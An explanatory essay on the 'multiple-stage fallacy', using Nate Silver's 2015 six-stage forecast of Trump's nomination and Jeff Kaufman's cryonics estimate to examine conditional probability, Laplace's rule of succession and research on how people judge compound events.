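# The Multiple-Stage Fallacy and Nate Silver's 2015 Forecast of Trump's Nomination

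## The 2015 forecast and what happened to it

In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Trump won it the following summer. People still discuss the forecast mainly because of Silver's method. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and multiplied the probabilities. In March 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and reasoning, made the forecast his main example of the "multiple-stage fallacy", his name for the error of making an outcome look improbable by listing stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying.

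Silver was then the best-known election forecaster in the United States. He had founded and still edited FiveThirtyEight, an ESPN-owned website that published statistical forecasts of elections and sport. He called 49 of the 50 states correctly in the 2008 presidential election, as Medrano recalled in the online magazine Bustle, and all 50 in 2012. Such forecasts average many polls from the last weeks of a two-person contest.

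Forecasters have much less evidence to use in predicting a nomination. Republican voters choose delegates state by state between February and June, and a candidate who holds a majority of them (1,237 in 2016) can win on the first ballot at the party's summer convention. If nobody has a majority, the delegates vote again, and many may switch candidates. Seventeen candidates entered the 2016 race.

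### Six stages and one multiplication

Silver called the article "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom". The stages follow the calendar:

1. Free-for-all: the months of 2015 in which a crowded field competes for attention.
2. Heightened scrutiny: the period when voters start to look hard at each candidate's strengths and weaknesses.
3. Iowa and New Hampshire: the first two states to vote.
4. Winnowing: weaker candidates drop out and their supporters go elsewhere.
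5. Delegate accumulation: the long run of state contests that decides who has the numbers.
6. Endgame: the last stretch, in which party leaders might do everything they can to stop a candidate they dislike.

In March 2016, Silver looked back on the reasons for pessimism about the later stages in particular (Fortune, 2016). One was a theory that Trump was a factional candidate, the type who reaches 20 to 30 percent of the vote and stalls, so the winnowing of the field would be dangerous for him. Another was the expectation that the Republican establishment would step in.

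In Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, Peter Bruce, a statistics teacher, works through the arithmetic. Multiplying six 0.5s together gives 0.0156, which is 1 in 64, or 1.6 percent. Silver rounded this to 2 percent.

Whether the multiplication is legitimate depends on what the six 50 percents are probabilities of. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, written P(B|A). Suppose that in some town it rains on 30 percent of Saturdays and 30 percent of Sundays, but on 60 percent of the Sundays that follow a wet Saturday. The chance of rain on both days of a weekend is then 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent. Somebody who multiplied 0.3 by 0.3 would get 9 percent, half the true figure, because wet days come in runs. The general theorem is the chain rule:

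P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

and so on for more events. A forecaster who multiplies six correct conditional probabilities therefore gets a correct answer. But the last of Silver's 50 percents has to be Trump's chance of surviving the endgame in a world where Trump has already come through the early states, outlasted most of his rivals and piled up delegates.

Bruce thinks that Silver did not do this and treated the stages as independent. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016) think so too, and in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* they compare the estimate to winning six coin tosses in a row. We can't tell from the number alone whether they are right, because six independent coin tosses and six conditional probabilities of 50 percent both come to 1 in 64.

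Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam also offer a check that does not depend on whether the stages were independent. If all seventeen candidates had had the same chance, each would have had about 6 percent. Silver gave Trump, who was leading the polls, 2 percent, roughly a third of that. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam go on to argue that every candidate faced similar hurdles, so the same logic would give each of them 2 percent, although somebody had to win. This argument is less convincing, because Silver did not have to give Jeb Bush even odds at every stage, and an endgame in which party leaders try to block the front-runner is no hurdle for a candidate they like. The comparison with an equal share is harder to answer. It means that Silver needed strong grounds for thinking a lead in the summer polls was worth so little, though it does not refute the forecast.

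### The odds and the race

Silver later listed the odds of Trump winning the nomination that he and his colleagues had published, and Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* reprints the list. The odds were 2 percent in August 2015, 5 percent in September, 6 percent in November, about 7 percent in early December, and 12 to 13 percent by early January.

These numbers do not simply follow the original scheme. In that scheme each stage halves Trump's chance, so surviving one should double it, to about 3 percent after the free-for-all, 6 percent after heightened scrutiny, and 12.5 percent after Iowa and New Hampshire. In early January, before anyone had voted, Trump had survived at most two stages, but Silver's estimate had already reached the figure for three. Silver was therefore using judgment to raise his estimate, but from a very low start.

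Silver's commentary on the forecast stayed confident. In November he told the media to stop panicking about Trump's polls and put Trump's odds of winning the nomination above zero but considerably below 20 percent, as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: 'We basically got the Republican race wrong'* recounts. In December he updated the six-stages article to warn that the hardest hurdles were still ahead.

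Trump lost Iowa to Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then won New Hampshire. On the night of the South Carolina primary in February, the Princeton Election Consortium's *South Carolina (R) / Nevada (D) open thread* reported that he looked likely to take all 50 of the state's delegates and that Bush had left the race. By late March, bettors on the exchange Betfair gave Trump about a 70 percent chance of winning the nomination.

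The outcome was still uncertain at the start of April. Political Wire (2016) quoted Silver on the betting markets, where Trump's chances had slipped to 56 percent and bettors saw a 63 percent chance that the convention would need more than one ballot. Late in April, Trump won every county in Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island, according to the Cook Political Report. He won Indiana on 3 May and became the presumptive nominee. By 19 July, when Silver spoke from the convention in Cleveland for WBUR's *FiveThirtyEight's Nate Silver On Trump's Odds In November* (2016), Trump was the formal candidate. The convention fight that Silver had imagined for the sixth stage never took place.

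### Silver's account of the error

Silver's first explanation, in early May, was mostly about politics. He pointed to the volume of Trump's press coverage, the tribal loyalties of Republican voters, and the weakness of the party as an institution. His second explanation, an 18 May essay titled "How I Acted Like a Pundit and Screwed Up on Donald Trump", was about his forecasting method.

Silver wrote that the main fault was that the early estimates didn't come from a statistical model, unlike almost everything else FiveThirtyEight published. They were "subjective odds", or educated guesses. *Nate Silver and predicting Trump* (Old Hickory's Weblog, 2016) reproduces the passage, in which Silver also admits to having anchored on the initial forecast. That forecast was his prior, the probability he gave to Trump's nomination before seeing the new evidence. He criticized himself for updating that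 probability too slowly as evidence came in, and for reading the evidence selectively.

During the previous Republican contest, Silver had scolded experts for being too sure that Herman Cain, a businessman then doing well in the polls, could not win. Cain dropped out a month later. In 2016, Silver told readers that he had "over-learned" the lesson and become the overconfident expert himself on Trump, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*.

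*The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports Silver's explanation that there was no model because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and the records are patchy. This fits a little awkwardly with the main diagnosis. If the data were too thin to support a model, it is not clear that building one would have produced a much better number, and Morris doubts that it would.

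Silver thought 2 or 5 percent was too low, though he did not concede that Trump should have been the favorite. The MetaFilter discussion *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as saying that 10 or 15 percent "would have been entirely appropriate". Trump's nomination is poor evidence about the quality of a probability because it was a single event. Forecasters prefer to check whether the things they call 10 percent likely happen about one time in ten, which is called calibration and takes many forecasts.

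### Where 10 to 12 percent comes from

The calculation behind that range starts from a short list of earlier candidates whom Silver judged comparable to Trump. There were six or eight of them, depending on how strictly one counts, and all had lost. Taken at face value, a record of no wins in six tries suggests a chance of zero, which is absurd. The usual remedy is a uniform prior. Let p be the chance that a candidate of this type wins the nomination, and suppose that before looking at any cases every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the true chance is p, six losses in a row have probability (1 − p)^6. Weight each possible p by that probability, take the average, and the answer is 1/8. In general the estimate is

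(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

which statisticians call Laplace's rule of succession. It has the same effect as adding two imaginary candidates to the record, one who won and one who lost. No successes in six cases gives 1/8, or 12.5 percent. No successes in eight gives 1/10.

The result depends heavily on those two imaginary candidates. With no evidence, the rule returns 50 percent, a strange starting point for one of seventeen contenders. On the day Silver's essay appeared, a reader of the blog run by Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who forecasts elections from polls, argued that one might just as well start from 1 in 16, since there were about sixteen candidates in the race. If that prior is given the same weight as the uniform one, the rule becomes (successes + 1/8) / (cases + 2). No successes in six cases then gives 1/64, or 1.6 percent, which by coincidence is exactly what the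 six stages had produced.

So Silver's revised figure is no more a product of the historical record than the original was. Wang (2016) made a similar criticism in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. He agreed that the lack of a real model was a mistake, but rightly objected that choosing a prior takes judgment and that a figure such as 10 to 12 percent only makes that judgment look rigorous. He also suspected that Silver chose a number high enough to reduce embarrassment and low enough to preserve credibility, and would not have revised anything had Trump lost, though this is only a suspicion.

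Wang trusted the polls instead. In a New Year analysis for the Princeton Election Consortium, he looked only at where eventual nominees had ranked in the polls at the same point in earlier races, not at how many votes each candidate would get. Trump led nationally by about 20 points, ranked first in New Hampshire and second in Iowa, and was the only Republican in the top two in all three. Wang's table of contests since 2000 has three other leads of about 20 points or more. George W. Bush and Al Gore kept theirs, but Hillary Clinton lost hers to Barack Obama in 2008.

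Two out of three is also a tiny sample. Laplace's rule gives 3/5, or 60 percent, for that sample, compared with 10 to 12 percent for Silver's list. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether Trump belonged with insurgents who had faded or with front-runners who had held large leads into January.

The polls were a good reason to choose the front-runners by January 2016, but it is less clear that they were in August 2015. Wang admitted having been too pessimistic about Trump in July 2015 because so many people viewed Trump unfavorably. In *Did data journalism lose* (2016), Wang wrote that it became possible to recognize Trump as a serious contender only sometime between that July and January. The polls are therefore a strong argument against Silver's later estimate of 12 to 13 percent, but a much weaker one against his initial 2 percent.

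### Two different diagnoses

None of the five points in Silver's May 2016 essay concerns multiplying stages, and neither does the explanation he gave ten years later. In *How Trump conquered the Republican Party*, Silver (2026) calls the forecast "the biggest mistake of my career" and attributes it to treating a pattern from a few past elections as an iron law. He also blames too much faith in *The Party Decides*, a work of political science which holds that party elites usually get the nominee they want and show their preference through endorsements. By his account, the forecast went wrong because he had mistaken beliefs about Republican politics and was slow to give them up.

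Yudkowsky made the diagnosis that later became famous, which concerns the form of the argument. A search for the phrase "multiple-stage fallacy" together with Silver's name found no instance of Silver using it.

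## How multiplying stages gives too low a number

Yudkowsky explained the error in a Facebook post in March 2016, during the primaries. He had earlier called the same style of argument the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", but he adopted the name "multiple-stage fallacy" after someone called Graehl pointed out a problem with the old one. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events alone, such as thinking Trump is more likely to lose Iowa and win the nomination than to win the nomination. Adding a condition can never make an outcome more probable, so the usual warning against the conjunction fallacy is sound. Yudkowsky objected to people using that warning to defend a very low number they reached by multiplying stages.

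The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, has a repost of the text, with Yudkowsky's permission. The repost includes a reply from Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the odds that cryonics would work Yudkowsky had cited as a far worse case than Silver's. Yudkowsky later published a revised version on Arbital, a site he helped found to explain technical ideas, and that version is now in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is more careful in places, referring to a "purported" fallacy and an "alleged" problem, but its conclusion is harsher. In it, Yudkowsky calls the method "a doomed methodology", whereas in the post he had said that he never reasoned this way and advised others not to.

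In both versions, the low numbers come from the same three errors. Forecasters judge the later stages without assuming success at the earlier ones, include stages that may not be necessary for the outcome, and choose probabilities too close to 50%.

### Forgetting what the earlier stages would show

Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably applied his August 2015 view of Trump as a factional candidate to the delegate contests of March to June 2016. Silver should instead have asked what he would believe about Trump if he had seen him win until March.

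By the time of the post, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's scheme gave him a 50 percent chance at each of the remaining two, or 25 percent for both. Yudkowsky reported that prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, put Trump's chance of the nomination at 74 percent. He did not say which markets, but *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday's primaries*, by the economist Rothschild (2016), gives the same figure for the start of 15 March, based on prices from several exchanges.

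An invented example shows how a gap of that size can arise. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a candidate is strong and passes each of six stages with probability 0.9, and a 90 percent chance that the candidate is weak and passes each with probability 0.4. Nobody knows which. The chance of passing the first stage is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45

Before the race starts, 45 percent is also the right answer for any other stage taken by itself. A forecaster who multiplies six of these gets 0.45^6, or 0.8 percent. The true chance of passing all six is

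0.1 × 0.9^6 + 0.9 × 0.4^6 = 0.057

or 5.7 percent, about seven times as much. The naive figure is too low because each success is evidence that the candidate is strong, which improves the odds at the next stage:

| Stages passed so far | Chance that the candidate is strong | Chance of passing the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 45% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% |
| 3 | 56% | 68% |
| 4 | 74% | 77% |
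| 5 | 86% | 83% |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives the correct 5.7 percent. After passing four stages, the candidate has a 64 percent chance of getting through the last two, while the naive forecaster, still using 45 percent for each, would say 20 percent.

Nearly all of the 5.7 percent comes from the possibility that the candidate is strong, because a weak candidate gets through all six stages only about 4 times in 1,000. Raising the chance that the candidate is strong from 10 to 20 percent would nearly double the final answer, so in a case like this the forecaster would do better to spend more time on that estimate and less on the individual stages.

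Multiplying the stages as though they were independent gives too low a number whenever the stronger kind of candidate has better odds at every stage. The result can be too high if success at one stage makes a later one harder. This was partly true of Silver's last stage, since party leaders have most reason to combine against a candidate they dislike when that candidate is about to win. If the effect had been large enough, Trump's odds would have fallen as he advanced, and the product would have overstated his chances.

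### Imagined surprises and real ones

Silver knew what a conditional probability was, as Arbital acknowledges. Yudkowsky replies that knowing the rule does not solve the problem, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprising event than when they see it happen. He offered this as a guess ("some sort of reverse hindsight bias or something?"), but psychologists had already tested a similar idea.

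Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, compared learning that an event has happened with supposing that it has. In the most relevant of their three experiments, 60 Princeton undergraduates estimated the probability that Bill Clinton had won or lost particular swing states in the 1992 presidential election. One group first saw the real result in another state, a second was asked to suppose that result, and a third got no information about another state. In theory, the first two groups should give the same answers. On average, students who had seen a result put the probability that Clinton had done the same in the second state at 64 percent. Those who had supposed it said 53 percent and those with no information said 51 percent, so supposing made almost no difference.

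The students who learned a result were also more accurate. Zhao and colleagues penalized each answer by its squared distance from the truth. The average penalty was 0.18 for the learners and 0.25 for the supposers, who would have done just as well by answering 50 percent every time.

This supports Yudkowsky's guess, with some reservations. Each group had only 20 students. In the other two experiments, which used decks of cards, supposing made people less accurate but did not lower their average answers. The election experiment shows that people respond weakly to suppositions in general. But because a Clinton win in a swing state is not very surprising, the experiment does not show that people respond most weakly to startling suppositions, the kind a forecaster has to make when most of the stages look unlikely.

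Even so, raising the probabilities too little after each success can make the final estimate much too low over six stages. If a forecaster raises the invented candidate's odds after each success, but only half as far as the table requires, the stage probabilities rise from 45 percent to 64 percent instead of 83 percent. Their product is 2.4 percent, which is three times the naive answer but less than half the true one. The forecaster could still truthfully say that all six probabilities were conditional. Kaufman, who defends forecasting by stages, concedes the point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* and treats it as a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

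### Stages that the outcome does not need

The chain rule gives the probability that every listed stage happens. This equals the probability of the outcome only if the outcome cannot happen any other way. Someone might estimate their chance of reaching the airport on time by multiplying the probabilities that the taxi comes, the highway is clear and the bridge is open. The product may be a good estimate for the taxi route, but they could also take the train, so their chance of arriving on time is higher.

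Yudkowsky wrote in his post that this error did not seem to have played a critical role in Silver's forecast. The revised Arbital page still uses the forecast to illustrate the error, because Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never happened. On 26 May, the Associated Press counted 1,238 delegates for him, one more than he needed for the nomination. Fortune (2016) reported that a few delegates who were free to choose had told the agency they would back him, and that he was sure to add to his total on 7 June, when 303 more delegates were at stake.

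Whether the sixth stage, "Endgame", was unnecessary depends on what it meant. If it meant winning a contested convention, Trump skipped it. If it meant surviving whatever party leaders might try at the end, he passed it, and Silver repeated the conditional-probability error by putting Trump's chance at 50 percent even if he arrived with a majority. Either way, the effect on the total is modest, since removing the stage would only double Silver's figure, from 1.6 to 3.1 percent.

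Bettors in March 2016 saw two ways Trump could win the nomination. He could win a majority of delegates, or he could win a contested convention if nobody had a majority. On the evening of 15 March, by Rothschild's figures, bettors gave him a 64 percent chance of winning on the first ballot. They put the chance of a second ballot at 36 percent and thought Trump would win a little under half the time if there was one, which added another 16 points, for a total of 80 percent.

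Yudkowsky seems to have overlooked this in his own arithmetic. To explain the 74 percent, he suggested something like a 90 percent chance that Trump would get enough delegates and then an 80 percent chance that he would win the convention. Arbital's version swaps the two numbers. But on 14 March bettors put the chance of a second ballot at 42 percent, which leaves at most 58 percent for a Trump majority. If "enough delegates" means a majority, the bettors were much less sure of it than either version suggests, and the rest of their 74 percent came from the second route.

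Silver thought the betting markets overestimated Trump's chances at a contested convention. At the start of April, they gave Trump a 56 percent chance of winning the nomination and put the chance of a second ballot at 63 percent. In a passage quoted by Political Wire, Silver complained that the markets "don't make a lot of sense". Together, the two numbers imply that Trump would win about 30 percent of contested conventions, even if he was certain to win whenever there was only one ballot.

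### Odds that drift toward the middle

A forecaster can remember to condition on every earlier stage, list only stages that are truly necessary, and still arrive at a number that is far too low. According to Yudkowsky, people tend to give middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can push the total as close to zero as they like. At one half per stage, n stages give

(1/2)^n = 1/2^n

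Ten stages give about 1 in 1,000, and twenty give about 1 in a million.

The correct probability for each stage can be extremely high. If an outcome that is 90 percent likely is divided into ten equally difficult stages, each must have a probability of about 99 percent. Most people would hesitate to say 99 percent about anything in politics, let alone ten times in a row, and a cautious person who says 90 percent each time ends up with 35 percent for the outcome. Yudkowsky thought that readers who had learned about the dangers of overconfidence were especially vulnerable to this mistake. Two stages whose probabilities multiply to 74 percent must average about 86 percent, and he argued that without a betting market to point to, a forecaster who gave Trump odds like that would have sounded reckless.

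The psychological evidence for a pull toward the middle is good. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, refer to a large body of research in which people's estimates are too high for events with probabilities near 0 and too low for events with probabilities near 1. They explain it by random errors of memory. In their model, a person estimates how common something is by counting remembered cases, and misreads each case with a small probability d. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

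P + d − 2dP

When d is 0.1, an event that is 98 percent likely gets an average estimate of about 88 percent. The true probability of passing six such stages in a row is 89 percent, but multiplying six estimates of 88 percent gives only about 48 percent.

Economists have found that doubt strengthens the pull toward the middle. In the experiments in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber 2023), people who were unsure how to solve a problem, or who faced a deliberately complicated one, gave answers closer to an intermediate value. In a summary of this research, Enke and Graeber note that people's estimates of stock returns, inflation and the distribution of incomes are compressed toward 50:50 in the same way. Forecasting the fifth stage of an unprecedented campaign ten months ahead seems at least as likely to produce such doubt as those tasks.

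Story details can have a similar effect. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) had participants judge which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Some clues were equally likely whoever was guilty, so they should not have changed anyone's answer. Participants often responded to them by resetting their answer to exactly 50 percent, even when the earlier evidence had pointed strongly to one suspect. The researchers classed 37 percent of participants as following this pattern when the uninformative clues were part of the story, but only 9 percent when a message stated that there was no new information. A list of stages is also a kind of story, and a vivid account of what could go wrong at each stage might lead readers to return to even odds. This is conjecture, because participants were not multiplying probabilities, and with two suspects, 50 percent is an obvious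 way to say "I don't know".

The pull toward the middle lowers the total only where the true stage odds are better than even. In Costello and Watts's model, there is no bias at 50 percent, and below that the bias makes estimates too high. If Trump's true chance at every stage had been 20 percent, a forecaster drawn toward the middle would have overestimated his chances. Silver's odds of exactly 50 percent at all six stages look more like round numbers than six separate judgments, but we cannot tell from the roundness alone whether the right answers were above or below 50 percent.

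The forecaster also chooses the number of stages, and Yudkowsky warned that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more of them. At 50 percent per stage, Silver would have given Trump a 12.5 percent chance if he had divided the same campaign into three stages, and 1 in 4,096 if he had used twelve. If the probabilities are right, splitting a stage doesn't change the total, because the probabilities of the two parts multiply to the original figure. For example, if a 50 percent stage is split into two equally likely parts, each should get about 71 percent. A reader who suspects padding can check whether the forecaster's probabilities go up as the stages get smaller.

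### The total and the stage odds

Yudkowsky's evidence bears mainly on whether Silver's stage odds were wrong, rather than on whether his 2 percent total was too low. He allowed that a low prior for Trump "might not have been crazy", since the nomination surprised many people, apparently including Yudkowsky. He objected to Silver's scheme because it implied that in March, even if Trump had passed the first four stages, he would have only a one in four chance of passing the last two.

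Correcting that implication does little to the original forecast. Silver's first four stages multiply to 1/16, or 6.25 percent. If the chance of passing the last two is 74 percent and not 25, the total becomes

0.0625 × 0.74 = 0.046

so Silver would have said 4.6 percent where the six coin flips gave 1.6. This is about three times as high, but it is still a forecast that Trump would almost certainly lose. To reach even 10 percent, the bottom of the range that Silver later called appropriate, the first four stages would need odds of about 61 percent each. A betting price from March can't show whether they deserved them, because by then Trump had already passed them.

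The invented candidate has the same mixture of a low total probability and high later odds. A forecaster who gave that candidate 2 percent at the start would be less than four points too low, but one who still used the original stage odds after four successes would be 44 points too low. Because a forecaster can be nearly right about the total in August and badly wrong about the remaining stages in March, the stage odds are worth checking separately.

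The comparison of 25 percent with 74 percent is also inexact. Silver's 25 percent was supposed to cover every way Trump might have passed four stages, including by narrow margins. The bettors knew how he had passed them and were also responding to the latest news. On 15 March alone, their estimate rose from 74 to 80 percent. Trump won Florida that day and drove its senator, Marco Rubio, out of the race, but lost Ohio to its governor, John Kasich. Rothschild thought even the loss helped Trump, because it kept Kasich in the race to split the opposing vote with Cruz.

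Two weeks later, Athavaley (2016) reported in *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops* that Trump's chance on the exchange PredictIt had fallen from 67 percent to 44 percent in the week to 1 April. The fall followed a run of missteps, and a difficult primary was coming in Wisconsin, but Trump had not failed any of Silver's stages that week. If Yudkowsky had written his post then, he would have compared 25 percent with 44 percent. Replacing 25 percent with 44 percent in Silver's calculation raises the total only to 2.8 percent.

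## Whether forecasting by stages is a mistake

Yudkowsky advised people to give up forecasting by stages rather than try to improve the odds they give each stage. He based this advice on two examples, Silver's forecast and the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that someone can revive them later. Yudkowsky called Kaufman's estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" and thought it showed all three errors more clearly than Silver's article did.

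### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Kaufman wanted to know whether to sign up for cryonics. People he knew from LessWrong guessed that the chance of revival was 1 in 2, while someone called George guessed less than 1 in a million, and neither side gave reasons. So in *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, Kaufman (2011) listed 31 things that could go wrong and gave each a probability. Thirteen could prevent a good freezing, such as relatives overruling the dead person's wishes. Seven could end the storage, such as nuclear war or a power failure. Ten could prevent revival, which Kaufman expected to mean scanning the brain and running it as a computer program. The last item was "other", and each of the three groups also included an "other".

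He had decided in advance that cryonics needed at least a 3 percent chance of working, or about 1 in 33, to be worth buying. It cost about $300 a year, and he would have paid at most about $10,000 a year for something certain to work.

The following year Kaufman cut the list to 24 questions and put them to five other people on a bus back from New York. Everyone chose an answer to each question before anyone spoke, to limit their influence on each other. Kaufman (2012), in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, gives the totals. The last column below shows the probability of success that would produce each person's total if it applied to all 24 questions.

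| Person | Odds of revival | Average chance of success per question |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 1 in 1.5 | 98% |
| Jim | 1 in 5 | 94% |
| Mick | 1 in 9 | 91% |
| Julia | 1 in 23 | 88% |
| Ben | 1 in 44 | 85% |
| Kaufman | 1 in 1,500 | 74% |

Kelly's total shows that a long list of stages doesn't have to produce a low answer. But the table also shows how sensitive the method is to the probabilities assigned to each stage. Even a fairly high average of 74 percent leads to odds about a thousand times worse than an average of 98 percent.

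Much of Kaufman's pessimism came from his doubt that current freezing methods preserve enough of the brain. He put the chance that they don't at 95 percent, while the others' estimates ranged from zero to 60 percent. He had been more hopeful until he read a neuroscientist's comment arguing that freezing irretrievably destroys details of the connections between brain cells. If Kaufman had used Kelly's estimate of zero instead, his overall probability would have risen twentyfold, to 1 in 75, which is still lower than 1 in 33. Someone who disagrees with Kaufman can therefore see which number to dispute first, and that winning that argument would not be enough. They would learn less from comparing two overall guesses, such as 1 in 2 and 1 in a million.

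### Kaufman's reply

In March 2016 Kaufman answered Yudkowsky's criticisms one by one. He agreed that forecasters can make all three errors, but denied that his estimate suffered badly from them.

Kaufman had a good answer on conditional probability. He had explained in a footnote to his 2011 estimate that each probability assumed nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. Societal collapse and the bankruptcy of a cryonics company are closely connected, for example, so his probability of bankruptcy assumed that society had survived. He had also thought it fairly unlikely that running a brain on a computer would cost too much, because a civilization that got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. He wondered whether Yudkowsky had missed the footnote.

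Kaufman left out other routes to revival because he saw only one that mattered. Doctors might conceivably repair and revive the frozen body itself, but he put the chance of success below 0.1 percent because the chemicals that protect the body during freezing are toxic. This answer is weaker than it looks, since his own total in 2012 was only 1 in 1,500, or 0.07 percent. If 0.1 percent was his ceiling for the whole alternative route, including it could have more than doubled the total, to as much as 1 in 600. Kaufman would still not have signed up, but a route can be left out as negligible only if its chance is small compared with the total.

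He particularly resented the suggestion that he was a motivated skeptic. He wanted cryonics to work, and two friends had mostly convinced him that it might before he tried the calculation. He also set the threshold first, so that he couldn't move it afterwards. He could still list too many ways for cryonics to fail, and he conceded that his first version had this problem. Its "other" entries together implied a 75 percent chance of failure for reasons he had not named. Four entries of only 29 percent each are enough to produce that figure, which reduces the final estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

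The 2012 version had a single "other" entry and left out steps that Kaufman thought very likely to succeed. According to Kaufman, Yudkowsky still regarded it as an "unpacking" trick that exploits how people's judgments change when someone splits an event into parts.

### Can anyone condition thirty estimates on one another?

A commenter under the repost of Yudkowsky's text accepted that Kaufman had tried to use conditional probabilities, but doubted that he could have succeeded. The commenter calculated that Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3 percent chance that both the freezing and the storage would go well. If both did, the commenter argued, there would probably be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make most of the later obstacles less likely. The commenter called tracing such explanations through some thirty estimates "a pretty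 daunting task".

With the chain rule, a forecaster has to imagine only one world per step, the one in which every earlier step has succeeded. But for a pessimist, these worlds become stranger toward the end of the list.

The LessWrong user aront described a further difficulty in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023). People often estimate something by stages because they disagree with somebody about it. Each stage's success would then be evidence that the other person understands the subject better, even if the forecaster can't see why. Aront compares the forecaster to a trader who loses money on three different companies in three days. The trader should hesitate before betting against the market on a fourth, even if the reasons for the four trades are unrelated. If the freezing and storage had worked in Kaufman's case, the optimists would have been right about much that he doubted, so he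 would have had some reason to trust them about revival too.

Aront concludes that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers, but also reports having seen no good evidence that it does so in practice.

### The objection to the name

Multiplying the probabilities is valid despite these difficulties, because the chain rule is a theorem. If the stages are all necessary and the product is too low, at least one of the probabilities must be too low. Defenders of the method joke about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the theorem is false.

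Commenters on the repost made a more serious complaint. One asked whether the supposed fallacy was breaking an event into stages or making the particular mistakes that Yudkowsky described. Others thought that calling something a fallacy makes it too easy to imply that an estimate is wrong. Yudkowsky's treatment of Kaufman supports their view. In his post, he did not identify any probability on the list that should have been different, and he overlooked the footnote when he accused Kaufman of ignoring conditioning, the charge that was easiest to check.

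The word "fallacy" may be defensible even if forecasting by stages isn't an error of logic. Psychologists call people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take the "planning fallacy", and that isn't an error of logic either. "Multiple-stage fallacy" would be a fair name in the same sense if people who multiply the probabilities of stages usually get estimates that are too low. Whether they do is an empirical question about how people judge probabilities.

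### Evidence that people should multiply

Kaufman pointed to sales funnels, the series of steps between seeing an advertisement and buying the product. He wrote that people who estimate a funnel step by step do much better than people who guess the final rate directly, but he gave no data. Funnels are also an unusually favorable case, because a business can count how many people complete each step, and Silver and Kaufman had nothing comparable to count. If 100 of 1,000 visitors to a shop's website put something in their basket and 40 of those pay, the shop can multiply 10 percent by 40 percent to get 4 percent. The 40 percent is already a conditional probability, because the shop counted only people who had put something in their basket.

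A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a research program that ran forecasting tournaments, commented in a discussion of Kaufman's reply. The participant recalled that the top forecasters used the method "all the time" and that nobody seemed to find it inaccurate. This is some evidence against a general ban, since the method evidently did not stop these people from forecasting well. But it is one person's memory, and we don't know whether they would have done worse without the method.

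The experimental evidence is better, and it suggests that people who don't multiply tend to guess too high. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between gambles on a single event and gambles on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe the bets. One paid if a person drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid if the person drew red seven times running from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time. The chance of that is

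0.9^7 = 0.48

so the single draw was the better bet, but a significant majority preferred the seven draws. People made the opposite mistake when one success in seven tries was enough. With a bag that was 10 percent red, the chance of drawing at least one red marble is 52 percent, and most preferred the 50 percent bet.

Tversky and Kahneman explain both results by anchoring. People start from the probability of a single draw, 90 percent or 10 percent, and adjust it too little. Tversky and Kahneman expected the same error to make plans look too likely to succeed, since a plan usually needs many things to go right. Kaufman hoped to avoid the planning fallacy by listing the steps.

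Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, found similar errors with a simple task. Respondents looked at three spinners like those in children's games and estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black. In an introductory example, the black areas covered about 60, 35 and 71 percent of the circles, so the right answer was about 15 percent. Anyone who answers above 35 percent, the chance for the least likely arrow, commits the conjunction fallacy. Across versions of the task, fewer than half of the respondents consistently avoided the fallacy, and the group greatly overestimated the combined probability.

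These are good reasons to do the multiplication on paper. However, the experimenters supplied or displayed the component probabilities. Yudkowsky's complaint was about forecasters who have to estimate those probabilities themselves, and experiments with marble bags don't test how well they do that.

### Evidence that splitting an event changes the answer

The studies most relevant to Yudkowsky's complaint examine what happens when someone describes the same event in more detail. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. People judge death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" to be more likely than death from "natural causes", although the two mean the same thing.

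Tversky and Koehler tested whether people take the extra detail as a hint that the researcher thinks the event likely. They had participants take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could read a hint into a digit from their own number, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent, so at least some were too high.

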